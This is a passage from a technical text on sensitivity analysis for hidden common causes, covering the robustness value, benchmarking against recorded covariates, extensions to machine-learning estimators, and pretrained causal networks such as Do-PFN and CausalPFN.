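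## Bounding the effect of an unmeasured common cause

Many tables have no valid instrument and too few columns to reveal a hidden common cause. An analyst can still ask how strong the hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, trace the idea to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer. Sensitivity analysis is still uncommon in some fields. They found a formal one in only four of 64 papers from leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomised experiment.

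### The robustness value

Suppose an analyst regresses an outcome on one feature of interest and some other columns. Cinelli and Hazlett describe the strength of a hidden common cause with two numbers:

- R_D² is the share it explains of the variation in the feature that the other columns leave unexplained.
- R_Y² is the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that the feature and the other columns leave unexplained.

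The omitted-variable bias formula then becomes

|bias| = √(R_Y² · R_D² / (1 − R_D²)) · standard error · √df

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of rows minus the number of fitted weights. The estimate itself is the t-statistic times the standard error. The bias is therefore as large as the estimate when the first square root equals f = t/√df. If both shares have the same value, RV, this condition is RV/√(1 − RV) = f, and solving it gives the robustness value:

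RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With t = 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f = 4/20 = 0.2 and RV = ½(√0.1616 − 0.04), or about 18%. A hidden cause that explains 18% of the leftover variation in both the feature and the outcome could reduce the estimate to zero. One that explains less than 18% of each could not. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) puts the general rule, a hidden cause that is weaker than this on one side has to be stronger on the other. In this example, the following combinations would all be just enough:

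| Share of the feature explained | Share of the outcome explained |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | 100% |
| 5% | 76% |
| 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% |

The first row is the extreme case, in which the hidden cause accounts for everything else that affects the outcome. The 3.8% is also the share of the outcome's leftover variation that the feature itself explains.

A small p-value doesn't guarantee a large robustness value, because even a very weak association is statistically significant in a large sample. With t = 4 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2%. Analysts can also ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to make the estimate statistically insignificant. In the example with 400 degrees of freedom, a hidden cause that explained about 10% of each would be enough.

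A large robustness value doesn't show that an effect is real. In the original smoking example, finger staining has no effect on lung damage, but regressing lung damage on staining alone gives a slope of 0.5, with a robustness value of 43% when there are very many patients. Smoking explains 50% of the variation in staining and 33% of the variation in lung damage that staining doesn't explain, which is exactly enough to produce the slope. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore refuse to propose a threshold above which a result is safe. In a poorly understood observational study, even 15% might not be reassuring.

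### Recorded columns as benchmarks

Analysts can judge whether a hidden cause of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with a column they have. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. The t-statistic was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 13.9%.

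The attackers bombed villages crudely and knew little about individual residents, but they singled out women for sexual violence. Gender was therefore probably the most important influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain 1% of the leftover variation in injury and at most 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes. This would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A cause three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the estimate might no longer be statistically significant. Someone who doubts the result has to name a cause that affected injury far more than gender did, or explain why gender is a poor benchmark.

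The comparison needs some care, because a column's own figures understate what an equally strong hidden cause could do. Take the table with staining, lighters and lung damage, where the fitted weight of staining is 1/3. Lighters predict part of smoking, so only the rest of smoking can bias this weight. In this example, that rest happens to be exactly as strong as lighters:

| Assumed hidden cause | Share of staining | Share of lung damage | Weight of staining after correction |
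|---|---|---|---|
| Lighters' own figures | 25% | 11% | 0.15 |
| Formal bound for a cause as strong as lighters | 33% | 25% | 0 |
| The rest of smoking | 33% | 25% | 0 |

The first share rises from 25% to 33% because lighters already explain a quarter of the variation in staining, and an equally strong hidden cause would explain a third of what remains. The second share rises because staining is a collider between lighters and the rest of smoking, and holding it fixed makes lighters look less closely related to lung damage. Cinelli and Hazlett give formulas that correct for both problems, and the *sensemakr* software for R and Stata, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, applies them. In their simulation, a hidden cause identical to a recorded one accounted for the entire estimate of 0.5, but the uncorrected comparison gave a remaining effect of 0.31.

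*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that some earlier methods can also give wrong answers about robustness when the recorded columns are correlated with the hidden cause, as proxy features are. Analysts can avoid this problem by considering only the part of the hidden cause that the columns don't predict, but then they have to make a harder judgement about how much smoking would add to a table that already includes lighters. They may also be tempted to choose a weak benchmark, because a hidden cause "no stronger than" an unimportant column can never have much effect.

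### Estimates from machine learning

The robustness value was originally for linear regression. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues extend it in *Long Story Short* to estimates from double machine learning, where flexible models do the adjusting. If θₛ is the estimate without the hidden cause, the true effect lies between

θₛ ± |ρ| · √(R_Y² · R_D² / (1 − R_D²)) · S

The data determine S, which is the ratio of the leftover standard deviations of the outcome and the feature when the effect is the same for everyone. The new term, ρ, is a correlation that measures whether omitting the hidden cause leads to related errors in the two models. For example, suppose the feature equals U² and U adds to the outcome, where U is hidden and normally distributed around zero. U explains all the leftover variation in the feature and the outcome, but U and U² are uncorrelated, so ρ is zero and there is no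 bias. An analyst who knows nothing about ρ can set it to 1, which gives the widest bounds.

For a yes-or-no feature whose effect may vary between people, R_D² instead measures how much more precisely one could predict who has the feature if the hidden cause were known.

The main application is to 401(k) plans, the tax-favoured retirement accounts that some American employers offer. In a 1991 survey, people whose employers offered one had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others. After adjustment for income, age, education and other columns, the difference was about $9,000 in a model with a constant effect and $8,000 in a more flexible one. The robustness values, here for bringing the lower confidence limit to zero, were 5.4% and 4.5%.

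Firms that offer a plan may also contribute to it, but the survey didn't record the firm characteristics that determine how much. The paper assumes that these characteristics explain as much variation in assets as three years of the largest matching contribution, 5% of income. In the worst case, they would explain about 4% of the leftover variation in assets, and the paper assumes they explain 3% of the leftover variation in eligibility. In the constant-effect model, the bias would be at most $4,196, and the lower confidence limit for the effect, after allowing for this bias, would be $2,497.

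The paper's conclusion that the earlier findings are relatively robust is fair for this particular hidden cause, but a robustness value of 5.4% is small. A variable with a partial correlation of only 0.23 with both eligibility and assets would reach that value, and an interest in saving might well be that strongly correlated with both if it also influenced where people work.

A popular alternative, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how much the hidden cause can change anyone's odds of having the feature. *Long Story Short* argues that this is stricter than necessary, because the bias depends on averages and not on the most extreme person. It also shows how to convert this limit into a limit on R_D². For example, if the hidden cause can at most double or halve anyone's odds, R_D² is at most 11% in the constant-effect model.

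*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to instruments. Researchers could use it to compare an imperfect instrument, such as the mother's education, with an ordinary regression that omits ability. All these methods still depend on judgement. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of open problems, notes that they usually require analysts to say directly how large a bias is plausible.

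### Bounds on attributions and recourse

Little work seems to bound feature attributions or the success of recourse by the strength of a hidden cause. Lee and colleagues give upper and lower limits for their counterfactual Shapley values, and von Kügelgen and colleagues do so for their recourse scores, but neither method lets the user specify that the hidden cause is weak. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis as complementary to their method, which divides up the confounding from columns already in the table.

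In simple linear cases, the existing formulas carry over directly. Consider the earlier loan applicant, who needs a raise of 1/(2(1 − α)), where α is the extra spending that each unit of income causes. Regressing spending on income gives α = 0.5. If a hidden cause may explain up to a given share of the variation in income, and the same share of the leftover variation in spending, the largest possible α and the raise that would be enough are:

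| Share of each explained | Largest possible α | Raise that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| 40% | above 1 | no raise is enough |

The bank could not promise that any raise would work without assuming a limit on the hidden cause. If it assumed a limit of 10%, it could advise a raise of 1.3, only slightly more than the original answer, though others could dispute that assumption.

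The same approach works for an attribution if someone reads it as a real effect. In the table of staining and lighters, a patient whose fingers are 2 units more stained than average gets a marginal Shapley value of 0.67 for staining. If a hidden cause explains at most 10% of the leftover variation in staining and in lung damage, the real effect of those 2 units is between 0.47 and 0.87. If the hidden cause is as strong as smoking actually is, the real effect is between 0 and 1.33. The Shapley value is 0.67 in both cases because it describes the model.

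This is harder to do for a boosted tree model or a neural network. The theory in *Long Story Short* covers averages over a population, but a Shapley value or a recommendation concerns one person. A hidden cause can distort the model's predictions more for some people than for others.

### Models pretrained on simulated causal systems

Like FADO, Do-PFN (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is a network that estimates effects in new tables after training on simulated ones, some of which contain hidden common causes. It builds on the design of TabPFN, a prediction network.

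Do-PFN takes a table of ordinary records, with one column marked as a yes-or-no treatment and another as the outcome. The user adds the features of a new case and the treatment value to set. Do-PFN then predicts a probability distribution for that case's outcome under the intervention. The estimated effect is the average predicted outcome with treatment minus the average without it. The user doesn't supply a causal graph, and the network needs no further training.

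Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Generate a table of ordinary records from it.
3. Set the treatment from outside in the same model and generate the resulting outcomes.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives those outcomes a higher probability when its input is the ordinary table.

Training repeats this for millions of models, but the network is small and took only 48 hours on a single graphics card.

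Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on simulated tables from six causal graphs. It predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary regression models, and about as well as methods that were given the true graph. In one of the six graphs, a hidden common cause made the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN still had lower errors there than the models it was compared with, and its predictions were appropriately uncertain. Every method did worse on tables with hidden variables than on tables without them, though Do-PFN remained the best.

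These results are less surprising than they sound, because the test tables came from the same kind of simulation as the training tables. Two other tests used real data on smartphone sales and law school grades, but the answers treated as correct came from models fitted to an assumed graph.

### Where the answer comes from when the effect is not identified

Robertson and colleagues prove that training brings Do-PFN's output as close as possible, on average over the simulated systems, to the true distribution of outcomes under an intervention. They stress that this doesn't mean Do-PFN can estimate every causal effect.

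Like FADO's, its estimate depends on the training simulations when several causal systems fit the table equally well. For example, the table of staining, lighters and lung damage fits both world A, where hidden smoking does the damage, and world B, where nothing is hidden and each unit of staining adds 1/3 to it. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | table) / P(B | table) = [P(table | A) / P(table | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

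The first ratio on the right is 1 for every possible table, so the odds after seeing the data are the same as before. For a pretrained network, those earlier odds are how often each kind of world appeared in training. If these were the only two candidates and 90% of the relevant training systems were like world A, the best estimate of the effect would be 0.03. If 90% were like world B, it would be 0.30. Collecting more patients would not bring the two estimates any closer together. (Do-PFN accepts only yes-or-no treatments, but the argument is the same for them.)

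The network's uncertainty comes from the same source. If the network gives world A a probability of 90%, world A may be the true one in 90% of similar simulated tables, but the hospital's table was not drawn at random from the simulator. A sensitivity analysis would report the whole range from 0 to 1/3 without indicating which end is more likely.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN narrows down the possibilities using subtle traces that causal structures leave in the data. This is plausible when relationships are nonlinear or noise isn't normally distributed, because the candidate worlds may then produce slightly different tables. But the traces help only if real relationships have the same forms as the simulated ones.

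CausalPFN makes a stronger assumption. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained it only on simulated systems that satisfy ignorability, meaning that the recorded columns include enough of the common causes to adjust for confounding. Its training data therefore included nothing like world A. Given a large table from either world, an ideal network with this training would estimate an effect of 1/3 with very little uncertainty. *CausalPFN* describes the model's uncertainty estimates as calibrated, but they can't account for a possibility that the training excluded.

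### Comparisons on the same simulated worlds

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third pretrained model, CausalFM, on 40 simulated worlds, changing only which columns the models could see. One version of the table included the common cause. Others hid it but included an instrument, two noisy measurements of the common cause, or the variable through which the treatment worked. Each of these versions contained enough information to identify the effect.

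None of the three models was consistently the best. CausalFM had the lowest error of all methods when there was an instrument. In the other three versions, the best method used TabPFN only for prediction and combined its predictions with an explicit causal formula. Most models' errors rose markedly when the common cause was hidden and no substitute was provided.

Another test changed the simulated worlds to see whether the estimates responded correctly. Reversing the common cause's influence on the outcome leaves the treatment effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed substantially. Doubling the real effect should double the estimate, but Do-PFN's estimates tracked this change poorly. The comparison puts these two models at some disadvantage, because they received instruments and noisy measurements as ordinary columns, with no indication of those columns' roles. However, an analyst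 who used the models as published would face the same problem.

Jung, Seo and colleagues tested the methods on real data from three randomised trials, using outcomes measured before treatment began, so the correct effect was zero for everyone. In one trial, CausalFM had the lowest mean squared error of all methods, 0.0016, compared with 0.125 for Do-PFN. However, a model that tends to predict small effects would do well on this test even if it could not detect real ones, and CausalFM had large errors on partly simulated data with nonzero effects. Because treatment was randomised, the test also doesn't show how well the methods handle hidden common causes.

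*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains networks on factual and counterfactual outcomes together. Jung, Seo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bellot and Dhir that extends pretrained models to partial identification, which gives a range of effects instead of a single estimate. In their own tests of such ranges, methods based on TabPFN came closest to the correct limits. A range suits a hidden common cause better than a single estimate does, provided its limits follow from stated assumptions and not from how often the simulator produced each kind of world.
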